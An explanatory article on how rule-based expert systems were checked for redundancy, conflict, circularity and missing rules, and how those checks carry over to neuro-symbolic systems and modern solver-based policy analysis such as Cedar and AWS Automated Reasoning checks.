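# What the verification of rule-based expert systems teaches about checking neuro-symbolic AI

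## What are expert systems, neuro-symbolic systems and verification?

An expert system is a computer program that holds a specialist's knowledge in explicit form, usually as if-then rules, and applies it to problems that would otherwise need the specialist. The first ones date from the 1960s and 1970s, and businesses adopted them widely in the 1980s. A neuro-symbolic system, or hybrid, combines such rules or logic with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Expert systems were the first AI programs whose builders systematically checked the knowledge itself for contradictions and gaps. Hybrids have brought explicit rules back, often in the hope of proving that a system is safe, so the older work is useful again as a record of what such checks could find and how systems failed despite them.

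### Rules and the engine that applies them

A rule has a premise, which states conditions, and an action, which states what follows when they hold. ONCOCIN, an expert system at Stanford, advised physicians on the care of cancer patients in experimental chemotherapy protocols. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give one of ONCOCIN's rules in full in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. The rule applies to the drugs in two named combinations. If the patient is starting the first treatment cycle after an aborted one, and the blood counts do not call for a lower dose, then the dose is 75 percent of the previous dose.

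The complete set of such rules is the rule base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a case and draws conclusions. The classic example of this division is MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s that advised doctors on which drugs to use for bacterial infections. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of its builders, explain in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) that they wanted to change medical rules quickly without changing the procedures that used them. The physicians on the project could then see at each meeting what followed from the rules they had stated. They also chose LISP, a programming language in which a program can examine and edit rules as data. This matters for verification because a program that can read a rule as data can compare it with all the others before the system has processed any patient's case.

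An engine can work through rules in two directions. Suppose the rule base contains "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the known fact A, concludes B, and from B concludes C. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal, such as determining whether C is true. It finds that C depends on B and that B depends on A, then asks the user whether A is true. The logic is the same in both directions, but the system behaves very differently. MYCIN worked mainly backwards, so a session with it consisted largely of questions to the doctor.

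XCON, first called R1, checked customers' orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, added missing parts and worked out how to lay out the components. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page on the system, classifies it as forward chaining and reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, XCON kept its rules in one memory and descriptions of the order and the configuration so far in another, called the working memory. On every cycle, the interpreter found the rules whose conditions matched the working memory, picked one and applied it. This changed the working memory, so a different group of rules matched on the next cycle. By September 1979, XCON had about 750 rules.

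When several rules match at once, the result can depend on which one the engine prefers. XCON relied heavily on a convention that favours the rule matching more of the data, on the assumption that someone wrote it for that special situation. In ONCOCIN, once one rule had set a value, the engine tried no other rules for that value. Two rules that contradict each other may therefore never conflict when the system runs, and a checker that ignores the engine can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Yet O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) note in their survey of the field, *Expert system verification and validation*, that developers who bought a ready-made engine generally assumed the vendor had verified it, although specifications of what such engines did were rare.

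### Verification, validation and what must never happen

People often confuse verification with validation. Preece gives the conventional distinction in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether it meets its users' actual requirements. He repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's description of verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". Verifying a rule base can be largely objective, since two rules either contradict each other or they do not. Validating it means comparing the rules with what an expert knows, some of which may never have been written down.

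O'Keefe and O'Leary argue that an expert system is difficult to check because it is both a piece of software, which can have bugs, and a model of human knowledge, which like every model will never be perfect. Software without bugs can still embody a wrong model. This argument applies whether or not people wrote the rules by hand. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, apply almost the same definitions of verification and validation to neuro-symbolic systems.

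Digital's acceptance trial of XCON gives an idea of how much work validation took. In October and November 1979, a group of six experts examined the program's output for 50 recent orders. The group spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest, about 58 hours in all, and found 12 mistakes. Trials like this can show that a system usually does well, but they are poor at ruling out rare errors. Suwa and colleagues observed that even hundreds of test runs seldom guarantee a fully debugged knowledge base, so they wrote a program that searched the rules directly for anomalies, which are patterns such as conflicting, redundant or missing rules that suggest an error.

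Expert systems tended to lack precise specifications to check against, because the problems they addressed were ill-defined. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report on applying the methods of software engineering to AI, proposed separating the minimum requirements on a system's competence from the desired ones. Preece gives the example of a program that plans how to load vehicles. The minimum requirement is that it must never produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the people operating the vehicle. A desired requirement might be that at least 90 percent of its plans come within 15 percent of the optimum, which is hard even to state because it may be unclear what the optimal load is. The minimum requirement is much easier to write down, and a specification that covers only what must never happen is still worth checking.

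Minimum requirements of this sort are an early form, within AI, of what researchers on hybrids call a safety property, a statement that a specified bad outcome never happens. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, give the standard example, that a system must never enter an unsafe state, and distinguish it from performance requirements, such as reaching a goal in a given time. The distinction matters because a useless system can still satisfy a safety property. For example, a loading program that rejects every load never produces a dangerous one.

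The builders of expert systems did not routinely prove that their systems met minimum requirements. Preece found many formal languages for specifying such systems but few documented cases of anyone using proof to verify what users required. Most of the systems gave advice that was good enough for a setting where errors were tolerable. Engineers of critical systems ask for more. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, count a system as assured only when there are good reasons to believe that a given harmful behaviour will not occur, or will occur very rarely (for example, once in a million demands).

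### How networks and rules work together today

Researchers disagree about how much the term "neuro-symbolic" covers. Mättas, Järv and Tammet use a narrow definition in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026. They require an explicit symbolic part, such as rules, programs or proofs, with defined operations that take a direct part in training the network or producing the output. A language model that only looks up documents does not qualify. Chiatti and colleagues use a broader definition that includes, for instance, industrial products in which ordinary hand-written code surrounds a network and enforces business logic. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of proof, because a verifier needs symbols with a fixed meaning.

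The best known of the finer classifications, by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, has six types, but Renkhoff and colleagues complain that it is often hard to tell which type a given system belongs to. For safety, the position of the rules relative to the network matters most, and four arrangements cover most cases.

In one kind of neuro-symbolic system, a neural network supplies facts to rules. DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, is a much-cited example. Its programs consist of logical rules, but a neural network supplies the probability of certain facts, such as what an image shows. The program then uses those probabilities to compute how probable a conclusion is. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point out that the logic also influences the network's training. So the network can learn from whether the final answer was right, without anyone labelling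 the intermediate facts.

A language model can also write the logic. Logic-LM (2023) has a language model translate a problem from ordinary language into logical formulas, then passes them to a solver, a program that computes what follows from them. Belle and Marcus regard this as an effective remedy for language models' tendency to make things up. However, it covers only the reasoning step, so if the model mistranslates the problem, the solver will correctly solve a different one. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, avoids this gap once a theorem is stated in formal language, because the network proposes steps and the proof checker Lean accepts only a valid proof.

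Rules can instead constrain training. A technique called semantic loss adds a penalty to the network's training objective whenever its outputs make breaking a rule likely. For example, a driving network might have two outputs, "stop" and "go", and a rule that both must never hold together. For some image, it gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and "go" a probability of 0.3. If the two are treated as independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the outputs satisfy the rule with probability 0.73. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that number, about 0.31. Training lowers the penalty, for example by reducing "go" to 0.01, which leaves a penalty of about 0.009. However, the rule is not applied after training, so nothing forces the penalty to stay low on an image unlike those in the training set. Belle and Marcus warn that networks may not obey the knowledge their designers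 put into the training objective.

In the remaining arrangement, rules filter the network's outputs while the system runs. Renkhoff and colleagues describe how this works in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by trial and error. Engineers derive a component called a shield from a formal safety specification. The shield checks each action the network selects and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In another version, the shield gives the network only safe actions to choose from. Chiatti and colleagues mention a similar method for language models, which gives zero probability to any output that would break a prescribed grammar.

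A filter of this kind gives a much firmer guarantee than a penalty during training, but the guarantee covers only the facts the filter receives. A grammar filter needs only the text, while a shield on a vehicle needs the positions of other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that in many physical systems it is difficult to build a guard that perceives its surroundings without machine learning. A shield meant to keep a network in check may therefore rely on a network for its own facts.

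### A delivery robot

A very small example, invented for illustration, makes these ideas easier to handle. A delivery robot has a camera and a neural network that turns each image into facts. It can report two, `person_ahead` and `path_clear`. The rule base has three rules:

1. `person_ahead` → `obstacle`
2. `obstacle` → `stop`
3. `path_clear` → `go`

With forward chaining, the engine starts from the network's report of `person_ahead`, derives `obstacle` by rule 1, and then derives `stop` by rule 2. With backward chaining, it starts from the possible conclusion `stop`, finds that this requires `obstacle`, and then checks whether the network has reported `person_ahead`.

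The builders also declare two forbidden combinations, sets of facts or conclusions that must not hold together. The first is `stop` with `go`, since the robot cannot carry out both commands. This is a requirement on what the rules may conclude. The second is `person_ahead` with `path_clear`, which is an assumption about what the network will output, and no rule enforces it.

The robot's minimum requirement is that it never drives at a person. A desired requirement would be that it delivers most parcels on time. Reading three lines is enough to verify that `person_ahead` always leads to `stop`. But the minimum requirement is about people, and the rules contain only a symbol for them. If someone steps in front of the robot and the network outputs only `path_clear`, rule 3 sends the robot forward, even though every rule works as written.

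MYCIN got its facts from a doctor at a terminal, and XCON got them from a purchase order. The robot gets its facts from a trained network, and in other hybrids a language model also writes the rules. Which checks developed for rule bases still establish something about such systems, and which old patterns of failure recur in them?

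## What can be checked in a rule base without running it?

A program can find four kinds of anomaly by reading a rule base without running it: redundancy, conflict, circularity and missing rules. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines all four and compares five checkers built between 1982 and 1989. The earliest checkers compared rules two at a time or within small groups. Later ones followed whole chains of rules, which finds more faults but can take hours instead of minutes.

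### Four kinds of anomaly

In the robot's rules, `person_ahead` and `path_clear` are inputs, because rules use them but no rule concludes them. `stop` and `go` are final conclusions, the ones the system exists to produce. `obstacle` is an intermediate conclusion, because rule 1 concludes it and rule 2 uses it. An input case is allowed if it contains no forbidden combination. A statement and its negation are always forbidden together. People who know the subject have to declare the other forbidden combinations, such as a patient being both male and pregnant.

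Let R be the rule base, E an allowed input case, and F(R, E) the set of final conclusions that follow from R and E together. Slightly simplified, the definitions are:

- Redundancy: for some rule r, F(R, E) = F(R − r, E) for every E, where R − r is the rule base without r.
- Conflict: for some E, every member of a forbidden combination follows from R and E.
- Circularity: some rules r₁, …, rₙ form a loop, so that the conclusion of each is a condition of the next, and the conclusion of rₙ is a condition of r₁.
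- Missing rule: for some E, F(R, E) is empty.

Redundancy takes several forms. A rule can never fire if its conditions include a forbidden combination, such as being both an undergraduate and a graduate student. A rule is useless if nothing uses its conclusion, which a typing error can cause. If a rule concludes PROFESOR, no rule with PROFESSOR as a condition will match it. One rule can also subsume another. If the rule base contains "A → M", then "A and B → M" adds nothing. More generally, a rule is redundant if a chain of other rules already leads to its conclusion. Suppose that professors have PhDs, people with PhDs have bachelor's degrees, and people with bachelor's degrees are graduates. A separate rule that professors are graduates is then a shortcut. It may make the system faster, but anyone who changes one of the other three rules has to remember it.

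The same anomaly can have opposite causes. When "A → M" subsumes "A and B → M", the longer rule may be redundant, in which case the builders can delete it, or the shorter rule may have been meant to read "A and C → M", in which case they need to add the missing condition. All these programs therefore leave the decision to a person.

The definition of conflict refers to input cases because rules alone seldom contradict each other in the strict logical sense. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, give the pair "p → q" and "p → not q". Both rules are true as long as p is false, and a contradiction appears only when someone enters p. A rule base may thus be consistent with its current facts but inconsistent with facts it could legitimately receive later, so checking the rules against the current facts is not enough.

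A search for conflicts that covers every allowed input case can prove a safety property of the rule base as well as find suspicious patterns. If no case leads to the forbidden combination, the search has proved that the rules never produce it.

In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, ONCOCIN's developers Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe also regard conflict, unlike redundancy and subsumption, as certain to be a true error. Redundant rules do no harm in a system that uses only the first rule that succeeds, until someone revises one of them and forgets the other. But a system that adds up weights of evidence will count the same evidence twice if its rules are redundant.

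Loops are often deliberate. A rule base may contain both "student → enrolled" and "university member and enrolled → student". This works if the user can supply one of the facts in the loop and the engine detects when it is repeating itself. If the user can supply neither fact, neither rule can fire. In systems like OPS5, a rule language of the time, the engine does not fire a rule again on the same facts, so Preece and colleagues expect most such loops to cause no trouble there.

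The definition of a missing rule makes sense if each input case states, for every input, whether it holds. Taken literally, the definition also applies to an input case with no facts, so almost every rule base would have a missing rule. Preece and colleagues give an example with fully stated cases, in which a small rule base assigns people a status at a university according to whether they are members of the university, whether they are enrolled, and whether they have a bachelor's degree. An enrolled non-member is a forbidden combination, which leaves six allowed cases, and the rules cover three of them. One uncovered case is a member who is not enrolled and has no degree, such as a cleaner, and this looks like a real omission. The other two are people with no connection to the university, so it may be right that they get no status.

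### Comparing rules with one another

The five checkers are ONCOCIN's rule checker (Stanford), CHECK and EVA (both Lockheed), KB-Reducer (AT&T Bell Laboratories), and COVER (Concordia University, Montreal). They cover the anomalies as follows.

| Checker | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Missing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCOCIN's checker | within one group of rules | within one group of rules | no | within one group of rules |
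| CHECK | pairs of rules | pairs with identical conditions | yes | unused values only |
| KB-Reducer | whole chains | whole chains | yes | no |
| EVA | whole chains | whole chains | yes | unused values only |
| COVER | whole chains | whole chains | yes | yes, by selective search |

ONCOCIN's checker worked with decision tables. Suwa and colleagues divided the rules into groups that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, the program listed every combination of values for the conditions that the rules used, and worked out which rules applied to each. If two applicable rules set the quantity to different values, it reported a conflict. If they set it to the same value, it reported redundancy, and if no rule applied, it reported a missing rule.

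The worked example is a group of rules about the dose of the drug cytoxan. The rules use three conditions, each with two possible values, so the table has eight rows.

| Blood counts call for a lower dose | First treatment cycle | First cycle since radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | 80, 76 (default) | none |
| yes | yes | yes | 67, 667 | redundancy |
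| no | yes | no | 76 (default) | none |
| yes | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| no | no | yes | 82, 76 (default) | none |
| yes | no | yes | 69, 600 | conflict |
| no | no | no | 76 (default) | none |
| yes | no | no | none | missing rule |

Rules 76 and 80 give different doses, but the program reports no conflict because one of them is a default rule, which the engine uses only when all the ordinary rules fail. Rules 69 and 600 are both ordinary rules, and only rule 69 lowers the dose because of the blood counts, so their conflict could affect a patient. The two gaps are just as serious. In both, the patient needs a lower dose because of the blood counts, but no rule sets one.

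The program assumed that every combination of values needed a rule, but some combinations make no sense, such as the pregnant men and alcoholic infants that Suwa and colleagues mention. An expert therefore had to review the reported gaps. The review could be useful in itself. Once, when the program proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, the discussion showed that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single condition.

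The size of the table is a greater difficulty, because n conditions of v values each produce vⁿ rows. ONCOCIN's division into contexts kept the tables small, but not every rule base divides so neatly. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules set the same quantity, so nearly all of them would have gone into one table.

Because the method checks each table separately, it can also raise false alarms. Suppose the rules are "A → M", "not A → N" and "N → M". The table for M has columns for A and N, and no rule covers the row in which both are false. But that row can never occur, since N follows whenever A is false.

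CHECK compared every rule with every other. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) lists the anomalies it looked for, including redundant and conflicting rules, circular chains, and conclusions the system could never reach. CHECK kept its results in three tables, each with a row and a column for every rule. The first recorded how the conditions of two rules compared, for instance whether they were the same or one set contained the other, and the second did the same for their conclusions. The third recorded whether one rule's conclusion was a condition of another, and CHECK found circular chains by running a standard search for cycles on this table.

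CHECK reported a conflict only when two rules had identical conditions. It therefore missed the conflict between "P and Q → R" and "Q → not R", although both rules apply when P and Q are true. It was also weaker than ONCOCIN's checker at finding gaps. If an object's size could be small, medium or large and the rules used only small and large, CHECK would report that medium was unused, but it did not check for missing combinations.

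Neither program would find the conflict in the robot example as it stands. The conclusions of rule 2 (`obstacle` → `stop`) and rule 3 (`path_clear` → `go`) must not both hold, but the rules' conditions have nothing in common, so CHECK would pass them. ONCOCIN's checker would put `stop` and `go` in separate tables and never compare them.

The builders could make `stop` and `go` two values of one quantity, `command`. By the method that Suwa and colleagues describe, the table for `command` would then have a row in which `obstacle` and `path_clear` both hold, and the program would report a conflict there. (Preece and colleagues describe the check as covering only pairs in which one rule's conditions include the other's, so by their account it would still miss this conflict.) On Suwa's account, the program would report the conflict even if the builders declared that `person_ahead` and `path_clear`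 cannot both hold, because the rule that links `person_ahead` to `obstacle` belongs to a different table. A checker has to trace each conclusion back to the inputs to tell a real conflict from an impossible one.

### Following chains back to the inputs

*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) describes KB-Reducer, a program that computes, in a single pass, the minimal input cases that produce each conclusion. A case is minimal if every fact in it is needed to produce the conclusion. If "a or b" gives m, c gives n, and m and n together give p, then the minimal input cases for p are {a, c} and {b, c}.

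KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels. Rules that use only inputs are at level 0, and every other rule is one level above the highest rule it depends on. The program then works upwards. For each rule, it combines the input cases already found for the rule's conditions, drops any combination that contains a smaller one, and adds the rest to the list for the rule's conclusion. Rules that form a loop can't be sorted, so KB-Reducer always detects loops, but the builders have to remove them before the other checks can run.

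The lists make conflicts easy to find. For two conclusions that must not hold together, the program merges an input case from one conclusion's list with one from the other's. If the merged case contains no forbidden combination, it is an allowed input that leads to both conclusions.

In the robot example, the only minimal input case for `obstacle` is {`person_ahead`}, and through rule 2 it is also the case for `stop`. The only one for `go` is {`path_clear`}. Merging the cases for `stop` and `go` gives {`person_ahead`, `path_clear`}. If the builders have declared only `stop` and `go` a forbidden combination, KB-Reducer reports a conflict. If they also declare `person_ahead` and `path_clear` forbidden together, the merged case is no longer allowed and KB-Reducer stops reporting the conflict. The rules have not changed, and the network can still output both facts at once.

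The same method can check the robot's minimum requirement, as far as the rules can express it. The builders declare `person_ahead` and `go` a forbidden combination. Since `go` requires `path_clear`, any input case that produces this combination must contain both `person_ahead` and `path_clear`, which the builders have declared impossible. The rules therefore meet the requirement if `person_ahead` and `path_clear` in fact never occur together.

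KB-Reducer reports a rule as redundant if every input case it contributes to any list is also supplied by another rule. With "A → B", "B → C" and "A → C", it reports both of the last two, since each supplies {A} as an input case for C. The builders can delete either one, but not both. The original version of this check was faulty because its results depended on the order in which the program processed the rules. A later version corrected this.

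Ginsberg could guarantee that his method would in principle find every potential contradiction and redundancy, as long as the rules were no more expressive than propositional logic, which has no variables and treats each statement as either true or false. KB-Reducer did not look for missing rules.

EVA, the Expert Systems Validation Associate, worked backwards from the forbidden combinations. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues planned to translate rules from many expert-system languages into one logical form and check them there. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, tries to prove that all the members of each forbidden combination hold. When the prover reaches an input, it assumes that a user will supply that input. If the proof succeeds, the assumed inputs form an input case that triggers the conflict.

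Suppose that anything new and big is expensive, and anything broken and big is not. A new big truck and a separate broken big truck cause no contradiction, but a single truck that is new, big and broken does. EVA prompts the builder to say whether such a truck is possible. If the builder says no, EVA adds new, big and broken to the forbidden combinations. Every later check relies on this answer, so a mistaken no hides the conflict from then on.

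EVA checks for redundancy in a similar way. It takes a rule out, assumes the rule's conditions are true, and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. If it succeeds, the rule was redundant.

EVA could also use declarations about what words mean. If a builder declares that a submarine is a kind of ship, the program can detect that a rule concluding "submarine" may conflict with one concluding "not a ship". A program that only compares symbols would miss this conflict. EVA used classifications to find gaps. Given classes for boys, men and women, it would prompt the builder to say whether there should be one for girls.

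Some of the plans for EVA went beyond detecting anomalies. One component was meant to check the order of activities. In an example from Stachowitz and colleagues, an office must clear a paper before publishing it, but the rule for publishing requires only that the paper has been accepted, so the rules break the constraint. Another component was meant to use descriptions of a system's parts and their connections to prove that the whole system behaves as intended. Only some of EVA's components existed as prototypes at that point. Preece and colleagues later found it hard to judge the project, because its papers did not always separate finished work from plans and showed only toy examples.

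### Searching for missing rules

COVER combined the pairwise checks with a search like KB-Reducer's through chains of rules. It also searched for missing rules without listing every combination of values. To do this, it combined only inputs that the existing rules already connected, and it tried small input cases before large ones. When it found a small case without a conclusion, it skipped every larger case that contained it.

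Preece and colleagues illustrate this with three rules. Someone who is enrolled and has no bachelor's degree is an undergraduate. Someone who has a degree and is not enrolled is staff. Someone who has a degree and teaches is a professor. COVER reports two gaps, one for people who are not enrolled and have no degree, and one for people who do not teach.

The report about people who do not teach is too broad, because the rules already classify an enrolled person without a degree who does not teach as an undergraduate. Working through all eight combinations shows that the remaining gap is someone who is enrolled, has a degree and does not teach, which describes an ordinary graduate student. Preece and colleagues accept that a minimal report may leave out relevant facts. They prefer this to making the user search a long list of very specific cases for one simple omission.

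The robot has the same kind of gap. When neither `person_ahead` nor `path_clear` holds, no rule applies, and the robot gets no command. COVER would report separately that no rule uses the absence of a person and that no rule uses the absence of a clear path, since no rule connects the two inputs. The builders would have to work out that the problem arises when both are absent.

One rule base had 144 rules and 49 conditions with three possible values each. A complete table for it would need 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³. COVER generated about 11,000 input cases instead.

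COVER searches only combinations of inputs that the rules already connect. It is good at finding combinations that the builders overlooked among facts they had already related. It is much weaker if they never realised that two facts matter in combination, because no rule will then connect those facts and COVER may miss the gap. Preece and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the program's limits. A page earlier they write that its shortcuts never lose a missing case, but that must be wrong.

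### What the checks cost

Preece and colleagues group the checks by how fast their running time grows with the number of rules. The fastest ones test whether every condition has a source and every conclusion is used. Their running time is linear, so twice as many rules take about twice as long. COVER could run them in minutes, so a builder could repeat them after adding a few rules.

Comparing every pair of rules takes quadratic time, since n rules make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 570 rules, that is 162,165 pairs, which a computer can easily compare.

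In the worst case, the work of following every chain grows exponentially with chain length. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, estimate the number of paths as bᵈ, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of three rules give 27 paths and chains of ten give 59,049. KB-Reducer took 10 hours of computing time on a workstation of the period to check 570 rules, and generated 35,000 input cases. Preece and colleagues found this acceptable because the program could run unattended. After a change, it should also need to redo only the affected part.

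In theory, a rule base with n inputs can have up to 3ⁿ input cases, because each input can appear in a case as true, as false, or not at all. For 25 inputs, that is about 847 billion cases. Ginsberg argued that rule bases would rarely have that many, because people would have to write rules that distinguished them all.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a few chained rules can generate many cases. For instance, a rule may have 20 conditions, each with two rules of its own that establish it from different inputs. These 41 rules give 2²⁰, or about a million, minimal input cases for a single conclusion.

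Checking took less time in practice than the theory suggested, mainly because real chains were short. When Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five real systems, the time for the full check did not correlate with the number of rules. It depended on b and d, and it never came near the worst case. They suspected, from experience and anecdote, that short chains were the norm. All these programs built their cases explicitly, which modern logic solvers can often avoid.

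Running the checks that need the least computation first saves time and can also prevent duplicate error reports. Suppose that two rules both conclude N, a third leads from N to M, and a fourth leads from N to "not M". The fault lies in the third and fourth rules, but a program that follows chains will report two conflicts, one for each rule that concludes N. If the builders first compare the rules in pairs and repair the third and fourth, the program will report neither conflict.

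### What the checks take for granted

The results hold only if the rules behave like statements in logic. A rule must mean the same thing wherever it stands in the rule base, and firing it must only add its conclusion. Preece and colleagues also leave out certainty factors, the numerical weights some systems attached to rules and facts, because their meaning was poorly defined.

A further assumption is that inference is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. This is easy to violate by accident. For example, the robot's builders might close the gap in their rules with a default, "stop if no other rule applies". With no facts, the robot would stop, but if `path_clear` then arrived, that conclusion would no longer follow. The explicit rule "not `person_ahead` and not `path_clear` → `stop`" avoids the problem, provided that the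 network reports that no person is ahead rather than merely failing to report one.

Variables also limit what can be checked. A rule such as "Every professor has a degree" uses a variable to cover any number of people. Zhang and Luqi point out that when rules can use all of first-order logic, which allows such variables, no algorithm can find all the inconsistencies and redundancies in every rule base. Checkers for such rules must either restrict what the rules can express or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

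Rushby objected in 1988 that the theoretical foundation of these methods was poorly understood. Preece and Shinghal reject this objection, though they concede that the early papers were unclear. They consider it straightforward to define exactly what the early tools did, and they give such definitions in first-order logic.

The reply is convincing about the definitions but less so about the programs people actually wrote. Zhang and Luqi explain that in many rule languages a rule also works as a command that changes the working memory. It can add or delete facts, and the outcome can depend on which rule fires first. They quote an earlier verdict that constructing a semantics (an exact account of what a program means) for the rule languages of the time was "a hopeless task". Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) had developed a formal definition of consistency and what they called approximate semantics.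 Ten years later, Zhang and Luqi were still working on an approximate version and counted the lack of a proper semantics among the main gaps in the field.

Even the definitions were not entirely settled. Zhang and Luqi call a rule base complete if it can answer every question on an agreed list with a definite yes or no. For Preece and colleagues, a rule base has no missing rules if every input case leads to some final conclusion. A rule base that concludes `go` in every case meets this second definition, but it is incomplete by Zhang and Luqi's if the list includes whether to stop, because the rules prove neither `stop` nor its negation.

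Preece and Shinghal knew that real rules mixed logic with commands, so they proposed checking a conceptual model, a purely logical description of the knowledge kept separately from the program. But none of the five systems in their study had one, so they had to check the programs as written. They also warned that the checks assume certain properties of the inference engine without verifying them. Someone has to write down these properties, such as how the engine chooses between matching rules, and verify separately that the engine has them.

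## Do the checks work on rules written today, including by language models?

The checks work on rules written today, and most no longer need a special program because a general-purpose logic solver can run them. Amazon and other companies offer such checks for access rules, company policies and decision tables. A solver checks rules the same way whether a person or a language model wrote them. But the checks only test whether rules fit together, so false rules can still pass.

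### The checks as questions for a solver

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, text or sets. Both accept only formulas, so someone first has to write the rule base as one.

The obvious way is to write each rule as an implication, but this raises false alarms. "If `path_clear`, then `go`" does not rule out `go` when the path is blocked. The solver could therefore make `stop` and `go` both true with no input behind either, which the robot's engine would never do. The remedy is to state that a conclusion holds exactly when some rule derives it. For the robot, this gives three definitions:

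- `obstacle` ↔ `person_ahead`
- `stop` ↔ `obstacle`
- `go` ↔ `path_clear`

The declared constraint on the inputs is "not (`person_ahead` and `path_clear`)". The solver can now test for conflicts and missing rules by looking for allowed inputs that lead to both commands or to neither:

- Conflict: can the definitions, the constraint, `stop` and `go` all be true? No. If the builders leave out the constraint, the answer is yes, with both inputs true.
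- Missing rule: can the definitions and the constraint be true while `stop` and `go` are both false? Yes, with both inputs false.

Suppose the builders now add the rule "not `person_ahead` and not `path_clear` → `stop`". The second definition becomes `stop` ↔ (`obstacle` or (not `person_ahead` and not `path_clear`)). The solver then finds no way to make both commands false, which proves that no gap remains.

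To test whether a rule is redundant, the solver compares the rule base with and without it and looks for an input case where the final conclusions differ. Circularity can be checked without a solver, by searching for cycles among the rules. The builders should run that search first, because two conclusions in a loop can justify each other in the solver's formula without any input.

The older programs that followed chains listed input cases, while a solver can stop at the first case that answers the question. In the earlier example of 41 rules with about a million minimal input cases, the formula needs only 20 short parts of the form "a or b", and a solver can satisfy them at once. Some formulas still take exponential time, so the old worst case remains.

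### Access-control policies

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, for writing rules about who may do what with which data. Each rule, or policy, permits or forbids certain requests. The system allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, and denies it otherwise. Every request therefore gets exactly one answer, so conflicts and missing rules in the strict sense cannot occur.

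AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a set of tools, released in June 2025, that looks for the same mistakes in four other forms. A permit may have no effect, and so be redundant, because another permit already covers all its requests or because its own conditions contradict each other. A forbid may cancel everything that a permit allows, which is a conflict that the language resolves without reporting it. The policies may also deny every request for some action, which suggests a missing permit. Loops cannot arise between policies, because no policy uses another's conclusion.

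The tools can also compare two versions of a policy set. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets users see their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this policy into three: one permits owners, one permits image files, and one forbids private files. The solver finds that the new version, which looks equivalent, allows less because owners can no longer see their own private photos. When the exception for private files is attached only to the permit for image files, the solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. A few tests such as "can Alice view this photo?" could easily have missed the difference.

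*Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, reports that such comparisons took between about 45 and 134 milliseconds for each of three example applications, including the time to build the formulas. The policy sets were small, and a variant of one application had only four policies and a template. The timings therefore do not show how the method would perform on the 570 rules that took KB-Reducer ten hours.

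The designers kept Cedar simple enough that the solver can always decide the formulas it receives, but those formulas must include background facts. For example, a policy might check whether team A belongs to team B while B belongs to A. This never happens in a valid hierarchy, but the solver will report it as a possible case unless the formulas rule it out. Ruling it out for all teams would have made the problem undecidable, meaning that no program could be sure of answering it, so the compiler rules it out only for the objects that a policy mentions. These added constraints are the modern counterpart of declaring forbidden combinations.

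Cedar's developers also checked the engine, a task that buyers of expert-system engines generally left to the vendor. They wrote a formal model of the engine in Lean and proved, for example, that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Then they ran the model and the real program on the same random inputs. This and related testing found nearly two dozen bugs.

### Company policies and decision tables

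Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of AWS's Bedrock service, test a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. A customer uploads a document such as a leave policy, and language models extract variables and logical rules from it. A language model also translates each conversation into those variables, which causes separate problems. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a document can have up to 50,000 characters, and customers can split longer ones.

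AWS's current guide, *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, gives an example of two conflicting rules. One makes every full-time employee eligible for leave, and the other makes anyone with six months of service or less ineligible. As in Zhang and Luqi's example, the contradiction appears only when someone meets both conditions, such as a full-time employee with three months of service.

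AWS suggests merging the two into one rule, under which full-time employees with more than six months of service are eligible. If the merged rule replaces both old ones, this removes the conflict but leaves a rule missing, because no remaining rule establishes that a new employee is *not* eligible. Adding a missing rule can also create a conflict. For a policy that wrongly gives parental leave to all full-time employees, AWS suggests adding a rule that denies it during the first 12 months. The new rule will conflict with the original unless someone also edits the original.

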